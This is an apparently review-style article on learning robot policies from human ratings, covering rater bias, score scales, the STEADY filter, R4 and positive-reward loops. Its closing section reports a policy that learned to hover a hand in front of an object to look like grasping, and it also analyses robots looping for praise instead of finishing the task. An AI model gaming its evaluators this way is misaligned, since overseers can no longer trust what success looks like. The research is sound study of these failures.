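| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The two groups differ partly because of who took part. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online communities of dog trainers, who often teach with rewards alone. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to focus on rewards. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the learner mastered 90% of the task, and the counts leave out sessions in which the learner learned less than half of the task. The learner's appearance made no significant difference.

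Loftin and colleagues described these habits with a probability model. A rater first judges whether an action was right, with some chance of error, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose she misjudges 10% of actions, and responds to 90% of those she considers right and 10% of those she considers wrong. She will be silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally common, there is an 82% chance that an action was wrong when she is silent. The chance is 90% when she explicitly punishes it, so her silence is nearly as informative. If a rater had the opposite habits, there would be an 82% chance that an action was right when she was silent.

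A program can infer a person's feedback habit from the actions it has already learned to classify. Loftin and colleagues built one and tested it on their second group of volunteers, most of whom focused on rewards. It reached a fully correct policy in fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The gain would probably be smaller with crowdworkers, who mostly respond to everything. At Tufts, workers had to rate every clip, which removed the ambiguity of silence but also forced people to choose a label when they might have preferred to say nothing.

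### Rewards as guidance and as messages

An explicit "good" can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to something the robot hasn't done yet. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse, and could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. Although the instructions described these rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it still sat empty on the shelf, most likely as a hint to pick it up. In interviews, many participants said they had used rewards on objects to show Sophie what to use next.

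The learning algorithm credited each reward to what Sophie had just done. Likewise, if the gripper pauses beside the mug and a rater clicks "good" to mean "yes, go round that way", the program could reinforce the pause.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards in Sophie's kitchen were positive. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing the task correctly, so her success doesn't explain this tendency. Several said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing Sophie because she did not visibly react. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a positive reward partly reflects how the rater thinks learning works.

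In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people treat rewards as something for the learner to collect or as messages about what is correct. The two ideas lead to different ratings. If the learner is trying to collect rewards, people should avoid rewarding every step towards the goal, because the learner may shuttle back and forth like the gripper. People who use rewards as messages have no reason to worry about this.

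In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers rated 24 separate steps by virtual dogs on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Thirty-six workers gave ratings that would have let a reward-seeking dog earn a net reward by going in circles. To check that the workers would also see a net reward, the team asked them which combinations of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would find worthwhile. Results were almost the same when the slider offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) or only praise and scolding (35 of 40).

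Some workers may not have noticed the loops, since the steps came in random order. But people also kept rewarding intermediate steps when they trained a single dog over several simulated days, even after it had done the task perfectly for a week. Designers of learning algorithms should therefore expect people to keep rewarding each correct step.

The workers' ratings also fell into two large groups. Fifteen people rated the *action*, rewarding steps in the right direction and punishing the others. Sixteen rated the *place*, rewarding any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal, so they had not misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

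If the gripper backs away from the button over an empty part of the table, a person who rates its movement would click "bad", while a person who rates its position would click "good" because it has hit nothing. Both are reliable, in that each would probably repeat their own rating on a second viewing, but they are judging different things.

### Standards change as the robot improves

A person's own standard can also change over time. MacGlashan and colleagues' scripted-dog experiment showed that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour. They also describe *diminishing returns*, in which a teacher praises an action less and less as the learner adopts it. This saves the teacher effort, and Ho and colleagues observed it in their longest experiment. Rewards for correct intermediate steps fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but were still clearly positive on the twelfth day.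 Falling praise of this kind made the TurtleBot unlearn staying still.

One participant in the cup experiment by Huang and colleagues described a similar change. At first this person would "tolerate wrong catch actions" so that the robot could explore, and later gave more negative feedback "to push it to catch faster". The arm was replaying five recorded attempts, so it was not learning during this session. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, report the same kind of response in a preliminary analysis of 20 papers. Teachers used visible cues, such as a robot's gaze and responsiveness, to judge whether it was learning, and they adapted their teaching even to robots that followed a script.

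As a robot improves, people may start to judge it by different criteria. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators named their own criteria when comparing two attempts at a task. In early rounds of teaching a robot to fold shorts, the criteria were about whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot could fold reliably, they were about wrinkles and alignment. An attempt that won an early comparison might therefore lose a later one, even if no annotator made a mistake. If a single reward model were trained on all the answers simply as judgments of which attempt was "better", early and late answers could contradict each other.

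Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, compared people's standards for good and bad robots directly. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could push the arm to correct it. Half of them had an arm that would succeed in 75% of trials without help, and the other half had one that would succeed in 25%. The team expected people to trust the better robot and let more of its errors pass. The opposite happened:

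| | Better robot | Worse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the better robot and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is another possibility, because the worse robot needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which fatigue would not explain.

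These rates also show that an uncorrected trial was more likely to be a failure with the worse robot. That robot was heading for failure in 75% of trials, and people did not correct 11.3% of those, or 8.5% of all trials. They also left alone nearly all of the 25% heading for success, so about a quarter of uncorrected trials were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better robot. Wang and colleagues directly report this share as 4.1% for the worse robot and 7.1% for the better one, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. People corrected the robots physically, which takes more effort than clicking a button, so the rates may not carry over to ratings.

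More of the crowdworkers at Tufts became lenient than severe. They saw the same clips both times, so the shift can't have been a response to improvement in the robot's movements.

### When is a disagreement a preference?

Sometimes raters disagree because they care about different things, and neither is wrong. In another task, Torne and colleagues had a robot use a spatula to move toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt might pick the toast up with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Across 295 pairs of attempts at this task, annotators made 1,477 comparisons on particular criteria, about five per pair, and used 41 different labels for the criteria. Some labels may be synonyms, but asking only which attempt was better would have hidden this variety.

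Repeated labels from the same person help to separate preferences from mistakes. Suppose two raters each mislabel about 14% of clips by their own standards. Each will give a clip the same label twice about 76% of the time, and if they share a standard, they will agree with each other equally often. If they agree with each other on only 60% of clips, mistakes alone can't explain the gap, and the same arithmetic implies that they hold different views on about 31% of clips. Without the repeated labels, a researcher could not tell whether the 60% agreement came from different standards or from carelessness.

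The direction of disagreements can also show whether two people differ in more than strictness. If they differ only in strictness, the lenient one approves of everything the strict one approves of, and more. So if Ana consistently approves of the left-hand route and rejects the right-hand one, while Ben does the reverse, they must be using different criteria, and adjusting for strictness would not reconcile their ratings.

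To test whether a person's rating depends on the robot's past behaviour, a researcher has to show that person the same movement after a bad attempt and again after a good one. Repeating the movement in the same context won't reveal the effect. MacGlashan and colleagues varied the robot's past behaviour in this way, but they compared different groups of people. Huang and colleagues had some of the data needed for a simpler check of repeat ratings, since their ten attempts came from only five recordings and participants must have rated some movements more than once. They modelled differences between people but left changes in one person's ratings to future work.

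Raters can label movements consistently and still be relying on a mistaken belief, so it helps to ask for their reasons. For example, a rater might reject the gripper's step to the left because she thinks the arm will hit the box, or because she wants the button pressed sooner. A recording of the arm clearing the box should change her answer only in the first case.

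## Is a score from 0 to 10 a better signal than yes or no?

When the Tufts team trained a robot arm on the crowdworkers' ratings, the raw scores worked slightly worse than the yes-or-no labels, although scores can carry more detail. Scores did better only after a program had estimated which scores each person used to mean "good".

### What a score adds and what it leaves out

A score from 0 to 10 can tell the robot which of two good actions matters more. If the gripper takes a step towards the button and then presses it, a yes-or-no rater would mark both actions "good", while a rater with a scale might give the step a 6 and the press a 10. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, while a choice among eleven scores carries up to about 3.5 bits.

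Much of the extra detail that a 0 to 10 score can carry may be lost, because people use different parts of the scale and even one person may not space the scores evenly. As Yu and colleagues point out, the distance from 5 to 7 may feel different from that between 3 and 5, so a program that does arithmetic with the scores can produce misleading results.

A scale from 0 to 10 also has no fixed line between good and bad, which the learning algorithms need. COACH multiplies each change in the policy by the rating, so even a 2 for a terrible move makes that move more likely. TAMER picks the move with the highest predicted rating. If its predictions start at zero, a move that earned a 2 ranks above four unrated moves, and the robot repeats it. This matters at Tufts because the clips showed at most 100 of the 3,500 possible combinations of state and move.

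The simplest fix is to subtract 5 from every score, which makes scores below 5 negative. This works for a rater who treats 5 as neutral, but if a generous rater gives bad moves a 6, those moves still get a positive score.

People may also disagree about what the number measures. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024, *How Much Progress Did I Make?*) showed crowdworkers a robot making tea. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group of 18 scored the robot at each step and another 18 estimated how much of the task was complete. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the last step, the average score was 91, almost as high as the 95 for a perfect performance, while the average progress estimate was 23. The scorers had apparently judged the latest movements and ignored the missing cup.

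The scorers also disagreed more with one another in that recording, with an average standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 16 for the progress estimates. The ends of the progress scale are clearly defined, since 0 means the task hasn't begun and 100 means it is finished. Some of the disagreement in ordinary scores may therefore come from the vague question rather than from having many numbers to choose from.

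### Do scores track what the algorithms need?

Yu and colleagues expected scores to be noisier than binary labels and so to match the algorithms' targets less well. To check this, they took the target values from a fully trained policy and correlated each worker's ratings with three of them:

- the advantage, for COACH;
- the Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values of all five moves, for TAMER;
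- the move's rank among the five, for policy shaping.

The team used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the worker's ratings put the moves in exactly the same order as the target, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. None of the differences in correlation between the binary group and the score group was close to significant, with p-values of 0.81 for COACH's target, 0.97 for TAMER's and 0.75 for policy shaping's.

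A p-value of 0.97 means that, if the two groups were alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 97% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that they are alike. With 45 people in each group, even an observed gap of zero would be consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. If workers' correlations had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, scores could still be better or worse than binary labels by about 0.08. To show that the two are equivalent, the team would have had to decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

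The comparison also handicaps binary labels. Someone who approves of exactly the better half of the moves makes no mistakes, but their labels can't distinguish between the moves within each half. If the target takes a different value for every move, this person's correlation can't exceed about 0.87, while a perfect scorer who used all eleven numbers could reach almost 1. If the two groups had equal correlations, the scorers would have fallen further short of what their scale allowed, which fits the idea that the extra detail came with extra noise.

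Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores, so adding 3 to all of someone's scores would leave it unchanged. This means the test can't detect the problem that the scale has no set line between good and bad. Scores could order the moves as well as binary labels do and still mislead an algorithm that uses the raw numbers.

### How STEADY draws the line

Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics") to recover that line. It sits between the rater and the learning algorithm and turns each score into a positive or negative label with a weight. It assumes that a person's scores are a mixture of two groups, one for moves they like and one for moves they don't.

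STEADY starts by collecting 20 scores and splitting them at their average. A smaller example with eight scores works the same way. If a generous rater gives 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10 and 10, the average is 7.75, so 5, 6, 6 and 7 form the negative group and 9, 9, 10 and 10 form the positive group.

Now an 8 arrives. STEADY tries it in both groups and keeps the choice that leaves them further apart. It measures the gap by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that the scores in one group would have to move to turn that group into the other. When one group lies above the other, as it does here, this is simply the difference between the two averages:

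- With the 8 in the positive group, the averages are 9.2 and 6.0, so the distance is 3.2.
- With the 8 in the negative group, they are 9.5 and 6.4, so the distance is 3.1.

The 8 therefore counts as positive. The next score, a 7, would leave a distance of 2.83 in the positive group and 3.0 in the negative group, so it counts as negative, although it is well above the middle of the scale.

STEADY then gives each label a weight, which the paper calls a confidence degree. Let m be the average of the score's own group and m′ the average of the other group. If the score lies on the far side of m, away from the other group, the weight is

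1 + (share of the group between m′ and m) + (share of the group between m and the score)

If the score lies on the near side, the first share is subtracted:

1 − (share of the group between m′ and m) + (share of the group between m and the score)

Extreme scores are meant to count for more and borderline ones for less. The second formula doesn't quite do this, because its last term grows as a score moves closer to the other group. The term's sign may be a misprint for a minus. The table shows the signals for the ten scores under both versions, using a normal curve to describe the spread of each final group.

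| Score | Score minus 5 | Fixed split at 5 | STEADY, as printed | STEADY, with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | bad | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| 6 | +1 | good | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 7 | +2 | good | −0.86 | −0.14 |
| 8 | +3 | good | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| 9 | +4 | good | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| 10 | +5 | good | +1.86 | +1.86 |

Under the formula as printed, an 8 is stronger praise than a 9, but with the minus sign added, the signal rises steadily with the score. In either version, STEADY sets this rater's cutoff for approval between 7 and 8, while a fixed cutoff at 5 would count nine of the ten moves as approved.

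In the last step, if a new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY swaps the lowest score in the positive group with the highest score in the negative group. It skips the swap if the new score is itself one of those two, as the 8 and the 7 were here. The swap helps when the groups overlap, for instance when the positive group contains a 6 and the negative group contains an 8.

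The assumption of two groups can fail. If every move in the first 20 is good, splitting at the average will still mark some of them as bad. The Tufts clips came from six attempts of about 17 moves each, so the starting split used little more than the first attempt. STEADY also never discards old scores, so it may respond slowly when a rater becomes stricter or more lenient.

### The test on the robot

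To test whether the filter helped, the team trained a separate TAMER model on each worker's ratings. The five conditions had 45 models each, for a total of 225. One condition used the binary labels. The other four processed the same 45 people's scores in different ways: subtracting 5, splitting at 5, comparing each score with the average of a sliding window, and applying STEADY. The team chose a window of 20 after trying sizes from 1 to 200.

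Every model started untrained and learned only from the ratings. It then ran ten times on the real arm, and the team measured its return with the original programmed reward, where the highest possible return was 14 and the lowest was −50. STEADY's average return was significantly higher than that of each alternative:

| Ratings used for training | Average return compared with STEADY | Compared with binary labels |
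|---|---|---|
| Scores with STEADY | – | +4.22 |
| Binary labels | −4.22 | – |
| Scores split at 5 | −4.99 | −0.77 |
| Scores minus 5 | −5.12 | −0.90 |
| Scores with a sliding window | −6.07 | −1.85 |

A correct press earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 1, so a gain of 4.22 could mean about four more successes in ten runs, about four fewer wrong presses per run, or some mixture. Because Yu and colleagues don't report success rates, it is unclear how much more often the arm reached the button.

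The models trained with the two simplest treatments of the scores differed in performance by only 0.13. Splitting the scores at 5 discards the strength of people's approval, while subtracting 5 keeps it, so strength of approval, taken at face value, seems to have added almost nothing. The small deficits relative to binary labels may be due to chance, since the team reports significance tests only for the gaps between STEADY and the alternatives.

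The sliding window did worst even though it adapts to each person. One likely reason is that it relies on every stretch of 20 containing some bad moves. When the arm does well for a while, any score at or below the recent average becomes a punishment, including scores for good moves.

STEADY both finds a threshold for each rater and reweights the labels, and the team did not test these steps separately. Much of the benefit could come from the threshold alone. The experiment also compared these processed scores with unfiltered binary labels. Correcting errors in the binary labels might have narrowed the gap.

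The comparison between STEADY and the other treatments of scores is the most reliable, because the same people gave the ratings. Different people gave the binary labels, and one group may by chance have been more careful or understood the task better. The ratings that motivated STEADY's design were also used to test it, so its advantage might shrink with new raters.

Finally, every label came from fixed recordings. Raters never watched the model they were training, so they could not adjust their ratings to its progress, and it could not show them unfamiliar situations. The result shows that STEADY can learn more from a stored set of scores for one simple task. Live teaching would be a harder test, because people's standards depend partly on what the learner has been doing.

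### Methods that use only the order

Another way around the missing line is to use the scores only to decide which behaviour was better. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* does this with whole attempts, turning every pair into a comparison that is less certain when the scores are close. A gap of five points counts as 99% certain and a gap of one point as 94%. The 94% looks too high for crowdworkers like those at Tufts, who often changed their score by more than a point when they rated the same clip again.

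A drifting standard is also a problem for this method, because a 6 in the first minute may mean something different from a 6 in the tenth. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, therefore compared only scores given close together. They used recorded ratings from 50 people who had continuously rated a program as it learned three computer games. They compared every pair of ratings within each window of ten (about five seconds), which gives 45 comparisons. If two ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale, they counted the pair as a tie. They trained a reward model for each person on these comparisons, and the program kept learning from that model after the person had left.

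Comparing nearby scores beat a model that predicted the raw ratings in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw-rating model in one game. Comparing scores helps when a rater's standard shifts slowly, but it can't correct ratings from someone who isn't paying attention. Unlike the sliding window at Tufts, it can compare two good moves without punishing either.

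The most recent of these methods is R4 ("Ranked Return Regression for RL"), which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor published in January 2026 in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. It builds on *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which gave each rating level its own band of returns and trained a reward model to place each attempt in the right band. R4 drops the bands and requires only that attempts with higher ratings get higher predicted returns.

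In each training step, R4 takes one attempt from every rating level, predicts their returns with a reward model and ranks them by those predictions. If a person rated three attempts 1, 2 and 0, and the model's predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1, the errors are 1, 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The program adjusts the reward model until the two orders match. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so the program can't use them to work out which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses a smoothed version of the ranks.

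Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, seven of whom rated a simulated reaching task in which a two-jointed arm had to move its tip to a red target and hold it there. Participants could use two or more rating levels, and all of them used between 4 and 12 rather than just yes or no, though the instructions did suggest a ten-level scale as one option.

With 100 ratings per person, R4 achieved an average final return of −27.7 in the reaching task, compared with −44.6 for White and colleagues' method (closer to zero is better). It also did better with a one-legged hopping robot. But seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, and the instructions told them which kinds of behaviour to prefer, so crowdworkers given only one short instruction might agree less.

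In a simulated test, R4 also tolerated small mistakes. When the team randomly moved 80% of the ratings up or down by one level, R4 did about as well as the older method did with 10% moved. However, random changes in both directions largely cancel out. If a person gradually becomes more lenient, a poor late attempt can get a higher rating than a good early one, and R4 would learn that order.

R4's human experiment compared two ways of learning from ratings with several levels. It supports using only the order of the scores, but it doesn't show that scores are better than yes-or-no labels, because no group in the experiment gave yes-or-no labels.

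### How much effort does each kind of rating take?

Scoring and yes-or-no labeling took almost equally long at Tufts, so a designer could collect about as many of either for the same money. Cost therefore gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

Comparisons appear to be slower than ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. White and colleagues found the opposite when 20 people taught simulated robots both ways. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they described comparisons as more demanding. This is partly because a comparison requires watching two clips. The ratings had just two levels, so the result favours yes-or-no labels as much as scores.

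One of the paper's co-authors tested how many levels are useful by teaching a simulated running robot with rating scales of two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. The test had only one expert rater and three runs per scale, so it is weak evidence that an eleven-point scale may offer more choices than people can use consistently.

People can also rate how strongly they prefer one robot movement to another, as they did with a slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). The robot learned considerably better from the slider than from plain choices, although people found the slider slightly harder to use. The slider needs no fixed line between good and bad, because its middle means "no preference".

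When people are asked for feedback can also affect how useful it is. In October 2026, Coroiu and colleagues published a virtual-reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates that a robot carried to and from a conveyor belt. Participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group answered a prompt after every third delivery, and the other opened the rating window whenever they chose. Both groups gave binary feedback, so the experiment compares ways of asking rather than types of scale.

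Prompts produced more ratings, 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no clear difference in mental workload or time per rating. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the prompted ratings were a poor indicator of how safe people felt. Among people who chose when to rate, those who felt less safe gave a larger share of negative ratings. A prompt after a delivery can miss the moment when the robot came too close, and by then people may rate the robot positively because the delivery succeeded. The wording may also have encouraged positive ratings, because the robot always stopped before a collision and so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient".

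## What do unreliable labels do to the learned policy?

A robot can learn well from ratings that are often wrong if the mistakes are random, because the right labels gradually outnumber the wrong ones. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage. If raters consistently praise a bad move, more ratings make the robot more likely to repeat it.

### How many labels does it take to outweigh mistakes?

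Policy shaping treats "good" as a claim that an action was right, and it has a formula for how much to trust such claims. Let C be the probability that a label is right, and suppose that mistakes are independent. Before any ratings arrive, the program gives an action an even chance of being right. Raters then label the action "right" r times and "wrong" w times.

If the move is right, the probability of those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If the move is wrong, it is (1 − C)^r × C^w. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the move is right is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones, Δ = r − w:

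P(move is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Five "right" labels and two "wrong" ones therefore count the same as three "right" labels alone. The table shows the program's confidence when "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by three, and roughly how many ratings a right move needs to reach 98.5% confidence. The first row uses the 14% error estimate for the Tufts crowdworkers.

| Chance that a label is right (C) | Confidence when Δ = 3 | Ratings needed for 98.5% |
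|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 99.6% | about 3 |
| 0.80 | 98.5% | about 5 |
| 0.70 | 92.7% | about 12 |
| 0.55 | 64.6% | about 207 |
| 0.50 | 50% | no number is enough |

At C = 0.5, a rater is equally likely to say "right" whether the move is right or wrong, so the label carries no information. Below 0.5, labels become useful again if C is known. A rater who is wrong 80% of the time is then as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, because the program can reverse every label.

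Griffith and colleagues combined this estimate with what the robot learns from the task's reward by multiplying the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the robot estimates from its own experience that "right" has a 30% chance of being the better direction and "left" has a 70% chance. If the labels indicate "right" with 98.5% confidence, the combined chance for "right" is 96.5%. If they indicate it with only 64.6% confidence, the combined chance is 44%, so "left" remains the more likely choice.

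COACH doesn't weight labels by reliability, and it can be slow to undo the effect of a wrong one. In the earlier example of a gripper that moves left or right with equal probability, one mistaken "good" raises the probability of moving right from 50% to 73%. If the gripper moves right again and the rater correctly clicks "bad", the probability falls only to 61%. The gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, so at 99% a single "bad" lowers the probability by only 0.02 percentage points. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predicted that this would make it harder for a teacher to correct a nearly settled policy, but they did not test it.

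### Random mistakes in Pac-Man and Frogger

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid and Frogger on a four-by-four grid. Simulated raters labelled the program's moves, and the team varied how often the raters responded and how often they were right. The program also received the game's points. The team compared policy shaping with three older methods that turn each label into a number. One of these, *reward shaping*, adds that number to the points.

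With perfect labels, policy shaping learned fastest in both games. When only 55% of the labels were right, it did about as well in Pac-Man as a program that received no labels, while the other methods did worse than that program. On the team's scale, where zero is the performance of the program without labels, policy shaping scored −0.01, reward shaping −0.47, and the worst of the older methods −2.87.

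Policy shaping had an advantage in this comparison because the team gave it the true value of C. They tuned the older methods for perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse. In a further test, they varied how strongly one older method responded to labels. With 55% of labels right, it did best in Pac-Man when it ignored them. When the rater labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, one older method beat policy shaping in Pac-Man but lost to it in Frogger.

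These results are now mainly of historical interest. The games were tiny, and the simulated rater always knew the right answer, with mistakes added at random. The tests show that policy shaping can tolerate random mistakes, but not how it performs when a rater is consistently wrong.

### Mistakes that more labels repeat

The rater in the earlier example believes that the gripper should line up sideways before it moves forward, so she rejects good forward moves. Suppose she also clicks the wrong button 14% of the time. She then labels most moves correctly unless she slips, but labels early forward moves correctly only when she slips. The table shows how often a majority vote among her labels is wrong.

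| Labels per move | Moves she judges correctly | Moves she misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The policy shaping formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so it fails badly when a rater holds a mistaken belief about a move. If she believes a good forward move is bad and rates it ten times, she will typically click "bad" nine times and "good" once. A program that sets C, the assumed probability that a rating is correct, at 0.86 would calculate odds of two million to one against the move. Other raters would help only if they did not share her belief.

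TAMER is also more vulnerable to systematic mistakes than to random ones. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, random mistakes on 14% of labels lower the average rating of a good move from 1 to 0.72 and raise that of a bad move from −1 to −0.72. The good move still has the higher average, so with enough labels the robot still picks it. On the forward moves, however, the rater's belief leads them to rate the bad move above the good one.

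### How praise can keep a robot from pressing the button

Positive bias is a systematic error that matters most when a robot adds up future ratings. Suppose a rater clicks "good" (+1) for every step towards the button and for the press itself. She clicks "bad" (−1) for most steps away, but approves of 30% of them out of kindness. A step away then has an average rating of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so each time the robot steps away and comes back, it gains −0.4 + 1 = +0.6 on average.

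When the gripper is directly above the button, it can press, which earns +1 and ends the attempt, or it can step away and return forever. With a discount factor of γ, the endless loop is worth:

(−0.4 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Pressing the button | Stepping away and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 29.6 |

Once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.78, the robot scores higher by repeating the loop and never pressing the button. At γ = 0.99, looping would still score higher even if the rater praised the button press ten times as much. Random slips alone wouldn't cause this problem if they affected all labels equally. A step towards the button would then average +0.72 and a step away −0.72, so a round trip would gain nothing.

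With γ = 0, the robot ignores future ratings and presses the button, because +1 is better than −0.4. TAMER also uses γ = 0, so the arm at Tufts could not have this problem.

Knox and Stone (2012) named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They had noticed that people praise even learners that perform badly. Across two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines a game. Griffith and colleagues also saw such loops under reward shaping, when their Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

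*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), a longer study, reused ratings from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. The researchers fitted a reward model to each person's ratings, then trained a program on each model with different values of the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The programs that failed to reach the hilltop collected more predicted reward than those that succeeded.

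Those people had trained a program that took only the next rating into account, and they might have rated one that also counted later ratings differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new trainers on Mechanical Turk to guide a virtual robot through a 30-square maze, with γ set beforehand to one of five values. Success again fell as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that earned more praise than punishment. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created such a loop, so asking people to be a little stricter would probably not be enough.

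Ignoring the future prevents the loops, but the robot then learns only which step people like in each place. People must teach it every step, and it cannot work out a new route. Knox and Stone found a way to keep γ high in the maze. When the robot reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start and treated the praise that followed as a result of reaching the goal, so finishing no longer meant an end to praise. Among 107 new trainers, success was about as common at γ = 0.99 as at lower values.

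To see what the robots had learned, the researchers blocked the usual route just before the goal. Of the 19 robots that had learned to solve the maze with γ = 0.99, nine found another route. Only one of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, and none did with lower values. The robots trained with γ = 0.99, which gave more weight to future rewards, had apparently learned something about where the goal was, not just which steps to take.

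This solution depended on the maze being small enough for the program to keep recalculating the value of every square. When Knox and Stone restricted the planning mostly to squares near the robot, as a larger task would require, the robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, up from 93. Praise made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones. A seven-jointed arm has far more possible positions than a maze has squares, so for robot arms the safer choice may still be to ignore most future ratings.

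### Which rating habits did most damage in simulation?

Huang and colleagues, whose five dimensions describe how people differ from a perfect simulated rater, also tested how each dimension affects learning. Instead of a robot, they used a taxi in a grid world that had to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The taxi learned through a mixture of TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from the task's own reward. Starting with a perfect simulated rater, they changed one dimension at a time and trained the taxi five times for each setting, with 2,000 attempts per run.

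Learning slowed when feedback was less frequent, slower or less accurate, but leniency did the most harm. As the simulated rater accepted lower-ranked actions, performance worsened until the taxi could no longer learn the task.

The gripper on the grid shows why leniency can be harmful. When it is directly above the button, pressing has a Q-value of 10. Each of the four steps away has a Q-value of 8.05, because the gripper can come straight back, so all four tie for second place. A simulated rater who accepts second-best actions would approve of all five actions, and a robot that relied only on this feedback would press the button only one time in five. Real people would be unlikely to praise a gripper for leaving the button. They are probably lenient in some situations and strict in others, so a simulation that bases leniency only on an action's rank may exaggerate the damage.

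Bias had surprisingly little effect. Only a completely positive rater significantly hindered learning, although bias mattered more in the first 250 attempts. Huang and colleagues suggest this was because the taxi had few possible states and plenty of time to learn. That explanation may not hold for crowdworkers, who gave 200 ratings each at Tufts.

The team's simulation of bias probably also made it less harmful. A positively biased rater in the simulation skipped some of the "bad" labels but never called a bad action good, so every label she gave was right. The rater in the loop example approved of 30% of the steps away from the button, which would count as leniency or inaccuracy rather than bias in Huang and colleagues' simulation. The result therefore gives little reassurance about people who praise a robot to be kind.

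### Learning to look successful

Raters can also agree with one another and give the same answers when asked again, yet still teach the wrong behaviour, because they can judge only what they see. In 2017, while developing their comparison method, Christiano and colleagues tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover in front of the object, so that from the camera's viewpoint it seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI's own account of the work, *learning from human preferences*, describes the policy as having tricked the evaluators.

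The reward model learned to predict which clips people would prefer. On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, and people preferred those clips to clips of obvious misses. The reward model therefore gave a high reward when the hand was in front of the object, and the policy learned to put it there, which required no intention to deceive.

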